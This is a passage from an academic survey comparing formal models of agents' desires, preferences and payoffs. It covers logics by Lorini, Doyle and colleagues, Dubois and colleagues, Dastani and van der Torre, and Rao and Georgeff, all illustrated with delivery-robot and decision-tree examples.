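The defence works less well when two good things are worse together than apart. Dubois and colleagues describe Paul, who likes cheese and likes wine, and should therefore enjoy having both at least as much as having either. But if the wine is corked, he won't want it with his cheese. In *Nonmonotonic desires*, Dubois, Lorini and Prade accept that φ-and-ψ can be less satisfactory than φ or ψ alone, and make a first attempt to model such cases.

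Suppose r envisages a fifth situation, in which it knocks Sam over while carrying the parcel upstairs, and ranks it below the other four. The worst situation now has the parcel upstairs, so r no longer desires that the parcel be upstairs. It desires instead that the parcel stay downstairs, since every situation with the parcel downstairs now ranks above the worst one. Lorini explains this with a proof that, as long as some situation is the worst, an agent desires φ exactly when a pessimist would prefer φ to not-φ. A pessimist compares only the worst case on each side. Lorini also defines a "realistic" preference, which compares only the situations that the agent considers most plausible. If r thinks the accident unlikely, a realistic preference ignores it, and r again prefers the parcel upstairs if the other four situations are all equally plausible. A designer might want r to give a small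 risk of injuring Sam some weight without letting it decide everything, but neither notion allows that.

### Every instance better than every alternative

The inference to φ-and-ψ doesn't hold for Lorini's second notion, strong desire. An agent strongly desires φ if it ranks every situation in which φ is true above every situation in which φ is false. In the original ranking of four, r strongly desires that the parcel be upstairs, because the parcel is upstairs in the top two situations and not in the bottom two. It doesn't strongly desire that the parcel be upstairs and the battery low, because that is true only at rank 2, and rank 1 is better.

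Nor does r strongly desire a full battery, since rank 3 is below rank 2. No other ranking could give r both strong desires. It would have to place "upstairs, low" above "downstairs, full" because of the parcel, and below it because of the battery. An agent that envisages both mixed outcomes can therefore have at most one of these strong desires.

Lorini's own example avoids the problem. Two vehicles meet at a crossroads, and each strongly desires not to lose time and not to collide. Unlike most pairs of desires, these two are nested, because neither vehicle envisages a collision without a delay. They are therefore compatible, and each vehicle can rank passing first, waiting second and colliding last.

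Doyle, Shoham and Wellman (1991), in *A Logic of Relative Desire*, prove how much this approach loses in general. They use a slightly weaker version, in which every φ-situation is at least as good as every situation without φ, so several independent desires can coexist. Suppose r desires in this way that the parcel be upstairs, that its battery be full and that the corridor be tidy. Then:

- r ranks "parcel only" at least as high as "tidy corridor only", because the parcel is upstairs in the first and not in the second.
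- It ranks "tidy corridor only" at least as high as "parcel and battery", because the corridor is tidy in the first and not in the second.
- It therefore ranks "parcel only" at least as high as "parcel and battery".

The desire for a full battery gives the reverse ranking, so r must be indifferent between the two. Once r has one of the three things it wants, getting a second adds nothing, and only getting all three can be better. The theorem covers any number of independent desires and leaves three levels: satisfying all of them, some of them or none. Doyle and colleagues call it the "no tradeoffs" theorem.

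### Better with all else equal

Doyle and colleagues address this by comparing only situations that are otherwise alike. An agent desires φ if it finds φ at least as good as not-φ in every case where everything else is held constant. To check r's desire about the parcel, we compare rank 1 with rank 3, where the battery is full in both, and rank 2 with rank 4, where it is low in both. r prefers the parcel upstairs each time. To check the battery, we compare rank 1 with rank 2 and rank 3 with rank 4, and r prefers a full battery each time. r therefore desires both. It doesn't desire the combination "upstairs and low". That condition mentions both facts, so nothing is left to hold constant, and rank 2 would have to be at least as good as every other rank, but it is worse than rank 1.

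The definitions agree about some conditions and disagree about others.

| Condition | No instance among the worst | Strong desire | All else equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel upstairs | desired | desired | desired |
| Battery full | desired | not desired | desired |
| Upstairs and battery full | desired | desired | desired |
| Upstairs and battery low | desired | not desired | not desired |

Only the all-else-equal definition gives the answers most people would expect in every row. It also handles the accident on the stairs better, because it holds constant a third fact, whether Sam gets hurt, and r can prefer the parcel upstairs both when Sam is hurt and when he isn't.

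Its weakness is that it doesn't settle the comparison r is most likely to face. Carrying the parcel uses up the battery, so r usually has to choose between "upstairs, low" and "downstairs, full". These differ in two respects, and Doyle and colleagues prove that desiring both the parcel upstairs and a full battery is compatible with ranking either outcome first. They conclude that desires alone don't always determine a choice, and that a designer who wants a unique choice has to add more detailed comparisons. For example, she could add that r desires the parcel upstairs over a full battery.

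Robot r got a higher payoff from delivering at moment 1 and from recharging at moment 2. If we represent this change by swapping ranks 2 and 3, r has the same all-else-equal desires for the parcel and the battery at both moments, even though its choice changes. Its strong desires do change, because at moment 2 it strongly desires a full battery and no longer strongly desires the parcel upstairs.

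The all-else-equal definition also shows a risk in splitting a goal into parts, as planning software commonly does. Suppose r has to move a desk in two parts, a top and a set of legs. The best outcome is both upstairs. Next is both downstairs, where someone can still use the desk, then the top alone upstairs, and last the legs alone upstairs. r therefore desires that both parts be upstairs, but has no separate desire for either part to be there, because if one part is staying downstairs, r prefers the other to stay there too. A planner that split the goal in two might carry the top upstairs even after learning that the legs wouldn't fit in the lift. Doyle and colleagues give the abstract form of this example and conclude that such a planner either risks acting against the agent's preferences or implicitly changes them.

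### Degrees of desire

Dubois and colleagues add strengths to the definition that excludes the worst situations. They assign each situation a degree of desirability from 0 to 1, with at least one situation at 0, and define the strength of a desire as the lowest degree among the situations that satisfy it:

Δ(φ) = min δ(w), over the situations w in which φ is true.

Here δ(w) is the desirability of situation w. Suppose r's four situations have degrees 1, 0.6, 0.3 and 0, from best to worst. Then r desires the parcel upstairs with strength min(1, 0.6) = 0.6 and a full battery with strength min(1, 0.3) = 0.3. Its desire for at least one of the two has strength 0.3, and its desire for both together has strength 1. In general,

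Δ(φ or ψ) = min(Δ(φ), Δ(ψ))

Δ(φ and ψ) ≥ max(Δ(φ), Δ(ψ)).

The inequality extends the inference to φ-and-ψ to desires that come in degrees. Under it, adding a condition never weakens a desire, which is why the corked wine is a problem for Paul.

A designer will usually work in the other direction, starting from a list of desires and their strengths. Each listed strength is a minimum, so listing the parcel at 0.6 means that Δ(upstairs) ≥ 0.6. Many assignments of degrees to situations satisfy such constraints. Dubois and colleagues choose the one that adds no desire beyond those on the list, which gives each situation the strength of the strongest listed desire it satisfies. If the designer lists the parcel at 0.6 and the battery at 0.3, "upstairs, full" and "upstairs, low" both get 0.6. The strengths are not added together, so once the parcel is upstairs, r has no reason to recharge. The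 designer can correct this by listing the combination separately at strength 1, but with many desires she would need many such entries.

Strengths also determine what happens when desires conflict. Under this definition an agent can't desire both φ and not-φ, because one of them must be true in the worst situation. Suppose r's list has the parcel upstairs at 0.6 and a full battery at 0.3, and someone adds a desire of strength 1 that the parcel be downstairs. Every situation now satisfies at least one desire, and the least satisfactory situation has degree 0.6. The revision rule keeps only the old desires that are stronger than 0.6, so r loses the desire for the parcel upstairs. It also loses the desire for a full battery, which had nothing to do with the conflict, because 0.3 is below 0.6. If the battery had been at 0.8, r would have kept it. Designers should know about this side effect before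 they let anyone add desires to a working robot.

### What a list of desires records

The main practical advantage of desires is that a designer can state a few without ranking every situation. Ten independent conditions produce 1,024 possible situations. Under the all-else-equal definition, she can write ten desires and leave most comparisons between those situations open, because Doyle and colleagues don't require a complete ranking. Lorini requires an agent to be able to compare any two situations it envisages, and Dubois and colleagues provisionally assume the same. In their logics, the designer can still state just a few desires, but the agent must have a complete ranking underlying them.

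A list of desires also records conflicts that a total payoff leaves out. If r recharges before delivering the parcel, the desire for delivery stays on its list, so r can return to the parcel once its battery is full. A payoff of 5 for recharging does not show what r gave up.

A third advantage is that a condition can explain an action by specifying what the action was for. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord need such explanations for the doctrine of double effect, a moral principle that permits some actions with harmful side effects provided, among other things, that the agent doesn't intend the harm or use it as a means to the benefit. They imagine two self-driving systems with the same utilities and available actions, each of which has to hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can. Only the system without this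 intention complies with the doctrine, and we can't identify it from the utilities. The example concerns intentions, but a recorded desire to kill dogs would be just as informative to an investigator.

The same paper shows that conditions alone are not enough, because the doctrine also requires the benefits to outweigh the harm by a sufficient margin, and no list of intentions can establish that. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord therefore add a function that assigns a number to each fluent at each moment. In their simulations, a death counts as −1, everything else counts as 0, and the total benefit has to exceed 0.5. Their system needs these numbers to weigh one death against two, and it still needs the intentions to distinguish killing as a means from killing as a side effect.

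The logic of Dubois and colleagues uses only the order of its degrees, so, like ordinal payoffs, the degrees can't settle a choice under risk. Suppose r can have "upstairs, low" for certain or take a gamble with an even chance of its best and worst situations. If the degrees are 0.6 for "upstairs, low", 1 for the best situation and 0 for the worst, the gamble is worth 0.5 on average, so r should take the certain outcome. Squaring the degrees preserves their order but turns 0.6 into 0.36, which makes the gamble the better choice.

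### Single desires or comparisons?

All three definitions begin with a ranking of situations and derive desires from it. A mind or a program could instead have desires as its basic states and produce rankings by comparing them. Schulz (2015), in *Preferences vs. Desires*, asks whether preferences or desires are more fundamental in the model of the mind that economists, psychologists and philosophers share. On one view, each basic motivational state concerns a single thing, such as tea, and an agent prefers tea to coffee because its desire for tea is stronger. On the other view, the basic states are themselves comparisons, such as a preference for tea over coffee.

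Schulz argues that the structure of rational choice theory doesn't settle whether an agent stores comparisons between options or a separate strength for each, even though the theory's axioms concern preferences. A robot's program could store "tea over coffee, coffee over water", or it could store the strengths 3, 2 and 1 and compare them when it has to choose. Both programs have complete and transitive preferences among the three drinks, so the theory fits both equally well.

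Schulz thinks computational efficiency doesn't settle the question either. Which design is more efficient depends on which choices the agent faces and how often they recur. If the agent has to choose between every possible pair of ten options, single desires need less storage, because they require ten strengths while a separate record for each pair requires 45 entries. But an agent that meets only a few of those pairs could store just the comparisons it uses, and it wouldn't have to retrieve two strengths and compare them each time.

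Schulz appeals instead to evidence about behaviour, suggesting that the preference-based view more easily explains certain patterns researchers have observed in actual decisions. The works he cites include experiments on intransitive choice, a study of such choices in food-hoarding gray jays, and several papers on preference reversal, in which people choose one gamble over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected. Fixed strengths can't explain a cycle in which an agent chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, just as utilities for outcomes can't explain the money pump. An agent that stores the three comparisons separately could easily choose in such a cycle.

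A defender of single desires can reply that strengths vary with the situation. Seeing A next to C might draw attention to A's price and weaken the desire for it, which would produce the same cycle. Random variation in strengths could also produce an occasional cycle, though not one that an agent repeats reliably. Both replies need an extra assumption about how strengths change, so Schulz's argument favors the comparative view as simpler. The argument doesn't rule out single desires, and evidence about people and jays can't show how an engineer has built a robot.

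An engineer can usually tell from a robot r's program whether it stores a strength for each desire or comparisons between desires, and the difference affects how she maintains the robot. If r stores strengths and she raises the one for delivering parcels, every choice that involves a delivery may change. If r stores comparisons, she can make it prefer delivering to recharging without changing how it ranks delivering against cleaning the corridor, but she then has to check that she hasn't created a cycle of preferences.

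## Translating desires into payoffs and payoffs into desires

An engineer may need to connect a robot that stores desires to planning software that works with numbers, or the other way round. Dastani, Hulstijn and Torre's *How to decide what to do?* compares classical decision theory with belief-desire-intention models and treats both utility functions and desires as representations of motivation, so it is reasonable to try translating between them. But numbers and desires don't contain the same information, so translating desires into numbers requires adding some, and translating numbers into desires loses some.

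### Desires in order of priority

In *Wat is a Joint Goal?*, Dastani and van der Torre write an agent's desires as rules. The rule x ⇒ y means that the agent desires y in context x. If x is always true, the agent desires y in every context. The agent uses belief rules to predict the consequences of its decisions, and it ranks its desires by priority, with no ties. A decision must include whatever the agent has already settled on, and it is feasible only if its predicted consequences don't contradict each other.

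To compare two decisions, the agent lists the desires that each would leave unreached. A decision leaves x ⇒ y unreached if its predicted consequences include x but not y. The agent ignores any desire that both decisions leave unreached and finds the most important one that remains. The decision that leaves this desire unreached is worse.

Suppose robot r desires, in descending order of priority, that the parcel be upstairs, that its battery be full and that the corridor be tidy. It can either take the parcel upstairs and do nothing else, or charge its battery and tidy the corridor. If no number of lower-priority desires can make up for a higher-priority one, r takes the parcel upstairs, even though the other option would satisfy more desires.

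The engineer can turn this into numbers by giving each desire a weight and adding up the weights of the desires an outcome satisfies. The table lists the eight possible outcomes from best to worst by the priority rule, with their totals under two sets of weights.

| Desires satisfied | Weights 4, 2, 1 | Weights 3, 2, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Parcel, battery, corridor | 7 | 6 |
| Parcel, battery | 6 | 5 |
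| Parcel, corridor | 5 | 4 |
| Parcel | 4 | 3 |
| Battery, corridor | 3 | 3 |
| Battery | 2 | 2 |
| Corridor | 1 | 1 |
| None | 0 | 0 |

The weights 4, 2 and 1 reproduce the ranking exactly. The weights 3, 2 and 1 produce a tie between the parcel alone and the other two together, although the priority rule puts the parcel first. To avoid this, each weight has to be larger than the sum of all the weights below it:

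w₁ > w₂ + w₃ and w₂ > w₃ > 0.

To see why this is enough, take any two outcomes and find the most important desire that only one of them satisfies. The outcome that satisfies it gains its weight, while the other can gain at most the sum of the smaller weights, which is less. The smallest whole numbers that meet the condition are powers of two, so with twenty desires the largest weight is 524,288.

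Many other weights also meet the condition, including 6, 4, 1 and 100, 10, 1, but they lead to different choices under risk. Suppose r can either charge its battery for certain or take a gamble that gives it an even chance of getting the parcel upstairs and achieves nothing if it fails. With weights of 4, 2 and 1, both options are worth 2, so r is indifferent. With 6, 4 and 1, charging is worth 4 and the gamble 3, so r charges. With 100, 10 and 1, charging is worth 10 and the gamble 50, so r gambles. The priority order doesn't favour any of these answers, so an engineer who picks 4, 2 and 1 because they are the smallest numbers has also decided, perhaps without noticing, how r will deal with risk.

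Awarding points for every desire that r satisfies can go wrong when a desire is conditional. Suppose r desires to mop the floor if it spills water in the corridor. It can then earn points by spilling water and mopping it up. Dastani and van der Torre's rule avoids this problem because it compares only unreached desires, and a robot that never spills water doesn't leave this desire unreached. The engineer can do the same with payoffs by subtracting a weight for each unreached desire. For the three unconditional desires in the table, the payoffs from the two methods always differ by 7, so either method works.

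A conditional desire can also discourage an agent from doing something it wants to do. In one of Dastani and van der Torre's examples, an agent desires to perform an action but has a more important desire that a certain condition hold if it does. The condition is false, so the agent does better not to act. Similarly, r might want to carry a second parcel but want more strongly to have a full battery if it does. If its battery is half empty, it should leave the second parcel behind.

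### From desires to a game and back

Dastani and van der Torre use the same comparison of decisions to turn a group of agents into a strategic game, in which each player chooses once without seeing the others' choices. Each agent's feasible decisions become its moves, and it ranks the results by the desires they leave unreached. The theorist can then look for a Nash equilibrium, a combination of decisions in which no agent could do better by changing only its own.

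This mapping is difficult when two agents' decisions are each feasible alone but contradict each other. In one of the paper's examples, r might plan to leave the lift on the top floor while s plans to leave it in the basement. A strategic game normally allows every combination of moves, so the designer has to rule this one out or specify what would happen. The mapping can also turn a few short rules about twenty yes-or-no choices into a game with over a million combinations. According to the paper, the main challenge for its theory is to find ways of reasoning about the rules directly.

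Their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma suggests how to go in the opposite direction. In the game between Adam and Eve, where each plays Dove or Hawk, Adam's desires would be:

- that he play Hawk and Eve play Dove;
- that Eve play Dove;
- that he not play Dove while Eve plays Hawk.

Adam satisfies all three desires if he plays Hawk against Dove, two if both play Dove, one if both play Hawk, and none if he plays Dove against Hawk. His payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1 rank the outcomes in the same order. Eve's desires mirror his, so both again end up playing Hawk.

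Adam's three desires are also the conditions that his payoff be at least 4, at least 3 and at least 2. Games in general can be translated into desires this way, by giving each player a desire for an outcome with at least a given payoff, for every payoff level above that player's lowest. A better outcome then satisfies every desire that a worse one does and at least one more, so the desires reproduce the player's ranking under any priority order. Rules of this kind can therefore describe the players of any strategic game with finitely many outcomes.

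The recipe assumes that a player's desires can be about what the other players do, as Adam's are. It also assumes that each player settles every choice, because a plan that leaves open whether Adam plays Hawk does not satisfy a desire that he play it. The recipe preserves only the order of the payoffs, so if Adam's 4 became 4,000, his desires would stay the same. The resulting conditions also may not make sense as desires. "That Eve play Dove" is easy to understand, but in a larger game the outcomes worth at least 3 to Adam might have nothing else in common.

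Dastani and van der Torre argue that any group decision, including an equilibrium that nobody likes, can be understood as the pursuit of joint goals, which they derive from the desires that the decision satisfies. When Adam and Eve both play Hawk, the joint goals are that neither player plays Dove while the other plays Hawk. These goals are a sensible description of what the players achieve, but they don't alone explain why both played Hawk, because both playing Dove would achieve the same goals. Dastani and van der Torre describe several of their choices as ad hoc and consider the method more interesting than the formal results.

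### Adding up basic desires

The weights 4, 2 and 1 are a special case of an additive utility function, which treats the utility of an outcome as a sum over the agent's desires:

u(o) = w₁d₁(o) + w₂d₂(o) + … + wₙdₙ(o),

where dᵢ(o) is 1 if outcome o satisfies desire i and 0 if it doesn't. With ten desires, the engineer writes ten weights instead of 1,024 payoffs. In return, she has to assume that satisfying a desire is worth the same amount whatever else happens.

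An example in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* does not fit this assumption. The agent in the example has two basic desires, meaning desires that don't derive from any others. It wants to be free from pain and to be admired, and its utilities are as follows:

| | Admired | Not admired |
|---|---|---|
| Free from pain | 5 | 0 |
| In pain | 1 | −5 |

Being free from pain adds 4 if the agent is admired and 5 if it isn't, so no single weight is right. As long as nothing is uncertain, this makes no difference. A weight of 2 for admiration and 1 for freedom from pain would put the four outcomes in the same order. The mismatch matters when the agent has to choose between gambles. An even chance of the best and worst outcomes is worth

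½ × 5 + ½ × (−5) = 0,

while an even chance of the two middle outcomes is worth

½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5.

Under either gamble, the agent has an even chance of being free from pain and an even chance of being admired. An additive utility function therefore assigns the two gambles equal value, whatever its weights. This agent prefers the second gamble, which guarantees it one of the two things it wants.

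Stronger interactions change the order of outcomes as well. When r has to move a desk in two parts, it prefers the top upstairs if the legs are already there and downstairs if they aren't, so the weight for moving the top upstairs would have to be both positive and negative.

The engineer can fix the sum by giving weights to combinations of desires. In the example about pain, she could start from −5 and add 5 for freedom from pain, 6 for admiration and −1 for having both, which gives the four numbers in the table. This is practical if only a few desires interact. Ten desires have 1,013 combinations of two or more, and if all of them matter, she might as well write out the payoff for every outcome.

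### Setting a threshold

The simplest way to get desires from payoffs is to pick a threshold and count an option as desired if its payoff is at least that high. In the two robots' table, r's payoffs are 6 for delivering and 4 for recharging at moment 1, then 3 for delivering and 5 for recharging at moment 2. For s, delivering has a payoff of 2 and recharging 1 at moment 1, then 8 and 3 at moment 2.

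With a threshold of 4, r desires to deliver at moment 1 and to recharge at both moments, while s desires only to deliver at moment 2. Infinitely many tables give the same desires. The 6 could be 600, the 1 could be −50, and r's ranking at moment 1 could even be reversed, with 4 for delivering and 6 for recharging.

A higher threshold can recover some of these rankings but may lose others. With a threshold of 5, r desires only its best action at each moment, but s desires nothing at moment 1, although it still does better by delivering than by recharging. No single threshold picks out the best action in all four cases, because it would have to be above r's payoff of 4 for recharging at moment 1 and no higher than s's payoff of 2 for delivering at that moment. The engineer could use several thresholds, as the recipe for games does. With enough of them, she would recover the whole ranking but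 not the sizes of the gaps between payoffs.

The threshold also depends on the scale. If the engineer multiplies all of s's payoffs by ten, s makes the same choices, but every option now has a payoff above 4, so s appears to desire all of them. A threshold is meaningful only if the payoffs have a meaningful unit. For example, if payoffs are pence earned for the firm and a trip costs 4 pence in electricity, a threshold of 4 separates the trips that earn more than they cost from those that don't.

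In their 1995 paper on BDI agents, Rao and Georgeff reduce payoffs to two values, so that an agent either desires something or doesn't. They do the same with probabilities and beliefs. They want a logic that suits agents without good estimates of payoffs or probabilities and that handles commitment to earlier decisions. One of their axioms requires an agent's desires to be consistent, which a threshold doesn't guarantee. With a threshold of 4, r desires both to deliver and to recharge at moment 1, but it can't do both. The engineer could reinterpret these as compatible desires to keep each option open, but r would still need a way to choose.

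A threshold works only for options that already have a number. The table about pain and admiration has no entry for being in pain, because that condition covers two cells. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* supplies the missing number with a rule Richard Jeffrey discovered in the 1960s. The utility of a condition is the average utility of the ways it could come about, weighted by how likely each is if the condition holds. On this approach, an agent desires a condition if it has higher utility than its negation.

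Suppose the agent believes that it has a 90 per cent chance of being admired if it is in pain and a 5 per cent chance if it isn't. Then

U(pain) = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4

U(no pain) = 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 0 = 0.25,

and the agent desires to be in pain. If it thought admiration equally likely either way, at 50 per cent, the figures would be −2 and 2.5, and it would desire to be free from pain. The table is the same in both cases. An engineer who wants to derive desires from payoffs therefore has to know what the agent believes, unless she considers only outcomes that settle everything the agent cares about.

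### A logic with goals and payoffs

A designer can keep both payoffs and desires instead of translating one into the other. In *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions*, first published in 1991, Rao and Georgeff (2013) describe a logic with beliefs, goals, intentions, probabilities and payoffs.

In this logic, a possible world is a tree. Its branches are the courses of action open to the agent, and a path is one complete course of events. An agent that is uncertain about something it doesn't control has several such trees to consider. Its belief worlds are the trees it considers possible. Its goal worlds are those same trees with only the branches it considers worth pursuing, and its intention worlds have only the branches it has committed to.

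Payoffs belong to the paths in the goal worlds. The logic defines them with this clause:

PAYOFF(ψ) ≥ α is true if and only if, in every goal world, every path on which ψ is true has a payoff of at least α.

The payoff of a condition is therefore the lowest payoff on any path that satisfies it. Dubois and colleagues define the strength of a desire in the same way, but they take the minimum over all the situations that satisfy the condition. The payoff function can also vary between worlds and moments, so the value of the same path to the agent can change from one day to the next.

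Rao and Georgeff illustrate the logic with a politician named Phil, who sits in the United States House of Representatives. He can stand for the House again, a race he is sure to win, or stand for the Senate. He could also retire, but he doesn't seriously consider it. Before choosing, he can commission an opinion poll that asks whether voters approve of his move to the Senate. Winning a Senate seat is worth 300 to him, keeping his House seat 200, and losing the Senate race 100.

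A decision theorist would draw this as a decision tree, with some nodes where Phil chooses, others where chance determines what happens, and a payoff at the end of each branch. Rao and Georgeff convert the tree into possible worlds as follows.

1. Take an event that depends on chance, such as the result of the poll, and make a copy of the tree for each way it could turn out.
2. In each copy, remove the chance node and connect the branch before it directly to what follows.
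3. Repeat this until no chance nodes are left, multiplying the probabilities along the way.
4. Treat each finished copy as a goal world, attach the payoffs to its paths and assign its probability to the corresponding belief world.

For Phil, this produces four worlds, because the poll can come out in favour or against and he can win or lose the Senate race. The race appears at several places in the original tree, since Phil can enter it with or without a poll. In the copies, it has to be a single event with one result per world. If every node had its own copies, there would also be worlds in which Phil would win the race with a poll and lose it without one.

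Which choice is best depends on his chances. If he has probability q of winning the Senate race, standing is worth

300q + 100(1 − q) = 100 + 200q,

which is more than the 200 for the House if q is above one half. Rao and Georgeff give a probability of 0.42 that the poll comes out in favour. Suppose that Phil's chance of winning is then 75 per cent, and that it is 25 per cent if the poll goes against him. The Senate race is worth 250 after a favourable poll and 150 after an unfavourable one, so he should stand for the Senate only in the first case. The whole plan is worth

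0.42 × 250 + 0.58 × 200 = 221.

Without a poll, his overall chance of winning the Senate seat would be 0.42 × 0.75 + 0.58 × 0.25 = 0.46. Standing for the Senate would then be worth 192, and he would do better to keep his House seat, which is worth 200. So the poll is worth 21 to him. He therefore intends to commission it, then stand for the Senate if it comes out in favour and for the House otherwise. Rao and Georgeff derive the same intention.

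The intention worlds contain only the branches that belong to this plan. In one of these worlds, the poll is favourable but Phil loses the Senate race and gets 100, although he would have got 200 on the House branch. If he chose the best branch in each world separately, he would stand for the Senate only when he was going to win, which he can't know in advance. The comparison therefore has to average over all the worlds he can't tell apart when he chooses.

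Phil could also be cautious and choose the option with the best worst case. The Senate race could leave him with 100, while the House never gives less than 200, so he would intend to stand for the House whatever the poll showed. His beliefs, goals and payoffs are the same as before, so the difference comes from the decision rule. Rao and Georgeff mark each intention with the rule that produced it.

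Retirement causes a problem for the payoff clause. Phil believes that he could retire, so his belief worlds contain that branch, but his goal worlds don't. No path in any goal world has him retiring, and a statement about every such path is true automatically, just as it is true that every unicorn in the House votes with the majority. The formula

PAYOFF(Phil eventually retires) ≥ 1,000,000

is therefore true, and so is the same formula with any other number. If a program compared options by checking such formulas, it would conclude that retirement was better than a Senate seat. Phil's own deliberation avoids this mistake because it only considers branches in the goal worlds.

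Payoffs in this logic thus depend on goals. If Phil began to take retirement seriously and gave it a payoff of 150, the formula above would become false, although nothing about retirement itself had changed. A designer could fix this by requiring that at least one goal world contain a path that satisfies the condition. She could also define payoffs over the belief worlds, but then she would have to give a number to every option the agent ignores. Ignoring some options saves time, which is one of the main reasons for building BDI agents, but it also means that Phil would never find out if retirement were his best choice.

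Rao and Georgeff introduce a related risk in their 1995 paper when they remark that a designer can, without loss of generality, delete every path with a payoff of zero from the worlds that represent desires. This is harmless if zero means that a path achieves nothing the agent wants, but not if the payoffs are utilities, whose zero is arbitrary. For example, subtracting 100 from each of Phil's payoffs makes losing the Senate race worth 0, the House seat 100 and winning the Senate seat 200, without changing his preferences, even between gambles. But deleting the paths worth zero would then remove every path on which he stands for the Senate and loses. The lowest payoff for standing would become 200, so even the cautious rule would select the Senate race.

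### Policies and intentions

Simari and Parsons (2006), in *On the relationship between MDPs and the BDI architecture*, relate the policies of a Markov decision process to the intentions of a BDI agent. They set rewards and desires aside because rewards serve to determine a policy and desires serve to determine intentions. They treat an intention as a state that the agent has committed to reaching, and they call the sequence of actions that leads there an i-plan.

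To get an i-plan from a policy, they start in the agent's current state and follow the policy, assuming that every action has its most likely result. When they reach a state with a higher value than those around it, they take that state as the intention and the actions that led to it as the i-plan. Suppose r's policy is to enter the lift when r is on the ground floor, ride up once inside, and hand over the parcel on the top floor. The i-plan is those three actions in order, and the intention is the state in which the parcel has been delivered. The policy also specifies what r should do if the lift stops between floors, but the i-plan leaves this out.

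Simari and Parsons also ask when a BDI agent would arrive at the same i-plan by itself. If actions always have their expected results, the agent only needs to choose the intention with the highest reward and then the i-plan with the highest reward, as long as it breaks ties as the policy does. If actions can fail, it has to choose the intention with the highest expected utility. This is hard because a BDI agent usually commits to an intention before it makes a plan, so it doesn't yet know how costly the plan will be or how likely it is to succeed. Simari and Parsons see this as the reason such agents struggle to behave optimally.

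In the other direction, they turn an i-plan into numbers that increase at each step. The i-th step gets i times the utility of the whole plan, and every action outside the plan gets zero. If the utility of r's plan is 1, entering the lift gets 1, riding up gets 2 and handing over the parcel gets 3. Value iteration, a standard algorithm, then spreads these values to the remaining states by repeatedly updating each state's value from the values of the states r can reach from it. If r ends up somewhere the plan didn't cover, it can follow the increasing values back to the path.

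These numbers do not measure what r wants. Riding in the lift gets 2 only because it comes second. The difference matters if r treats the numbers as rewards that it can collect more than once. Suppose that r can ride back down for nothing, and that each reward counts for 90 per cent as much as it would have one step earlier. Riding up and handing over the parcel is worth 2 + 0.9 × 3 = 4.7. Riding up and down forever is worth

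2 + 0.81 × 2 + 0.81² × 2 + … = 2 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 10.5,

so r would never deliver the parcel. To get the intended behaviour, the engineer has to make sure that r can earn each reward only once, or use the numbers only to mark the path.

A single i-plan also covers only the agent's current intention, and the agent may later adopt a different one. For a complete translation, Simari and Parsons consider every possible state, work out which intention and i-plan the BDI agent would adopt there, and record the action it would take. This produces a full policy without using rewards, but it would take at least as much computation as solving the Markov decision process directly. The opposite translation also has little practical use, because someone who already has an optimal policy can follow it without extracting intentions from it. For these reasons, Simari and Parsons describe their mappings as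 having theoretical rather than practical value.

Simari and Parsons are more hopeful about using i-plans to build policies when there are too many states to compute a good policy from scratch. A BDI agent's plans are usually less detailed than the ones in their proofs. To cross a building, r might plan only which rooms to go through, grouping together all the positions within a room. An engineer could turn the plan into a policy for moving between rooms and then compute a separate policy for moving around inside each one, which is a much smaller problem. They had not yet tested this idea in experiments.

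## Choosing and planning when payoffs change with time

In the robots' table, s gets 2 for delivering at moment 1 and 8 for delivering at moment 2. This payoff changes with the time of performance, and s can know both numbers in advance. A payoff can also change with the time of evaluation, as when s changes its mind about a later act. Suppose that at moment 1 s rates a delivery at moment 2 at 8, but at moment 2 it rates the same delivery at 2, which is less than the 3 it gets for recharging.

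### Two times in one payoff

The function payoff(agent, action type, moment) can't represent this change of mind. If the moment is the time of performance, as in Vacura's reading, the designer would have to write

payoff(s, deliver, 2) = 8

payoff(s, deliver, 2) = 2,

and a function can't return two values for the same arguments. If she treats the moment as the time of evaluation instead, she can write payoff(s, deliver, 1) = 8. But this no longer specifies whether s is rating a delivery now, which it puts at 2, or a delivery at moment 2, which it puts at 8. She needs a slot for each time, with the time of evaluation first:

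payoff(s, deliver, 1, 2) = 8

payoff(s, deliver, 2, 2) = 2

The original table covers only the cases in which the two times are equal.

The belief operator of the deontic cognitive event calculus has its own time, but that time doesn't represent a change in what an agent wants. Suppose the designer writes that s believes at moment 1 that the payoff is 8 and believes at moment 2 that it is 2. At least one of these beliefs must be false. They describe an agent that has received new information, not one that was right about its payoffs both times and has come to want something else.

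van Zee, Doder and colleagues (2020), in *Intention as Commitment toward Time*, keep the two times apart for possibilities and intentions, though their logic has no payoffs. An intention in this logic is a pair of an action and a time, such as cooking at time 1. The formula

◇₀ ¬◇₁ do(cook)₁

means that it is possible at time 0 that cooking will no longer be possible at time 1. In their running example, a household robot has enough money to buy food or cleaning equipment but not both. It can buy food at time 0, and it can buy equipment at time 1, but no course of events contains both purchases. A choice at one moment can therefore restrict what the agent can do later, even if its payoffs stay the same.

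### Planning ahead

Suppose s can perform each action only once. If it chooses the action with the highest payoff at each moment, it delivers at moment 1, when delivering has a payoff of 2 and recharging has a payoff of 1, and then it can only recharge.

| Plan for s | Moment 1 | Moment 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver, then recharge | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Recharge, then deliver | 1 | 8 | 9 |

By planning, s gives up 1 at moment 1 and gains 5 at moment 2. Robot r loses nothing by choosing one moment at a time, because delivering first gives it 6 + 5 = 11 and recharging first gives 4 + 3 = 7.

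A planner can still choose the action with the highest number at each moment if that number includes future payoffs. It calculates the number by adding the action's immediate payoff to the best total that would remain available afterwards. Algorithms for Markov decision processes use the same calculation over many steps. At moment 1, delivering is worth 2 + 3 = 5 to s and recharging is worth 1 + 8 = 9. These totals depend on what s can still do afterwards. If s could deliver twice, delivering at moment 1 would be worth 2 + 8 = 10, and s should deliver straight away.

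### When payoffs can be added

These totals assume that payoffs at both moments are on the same scale. If the designer multiplies only s's payoffs at moment 1 by ten, delivering first gives a total of 20 + 3 = 23 and recharging first gives 10 + 8 = 18. The best plan changes even though s's ranking at each moment stays the same.

A common scale isn't enough, because the payoffs must also be additively separable. This means that what an action contributes at one moment doesn't depend on what the agent does at other moments:

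U(x₁, x₂) = u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂)

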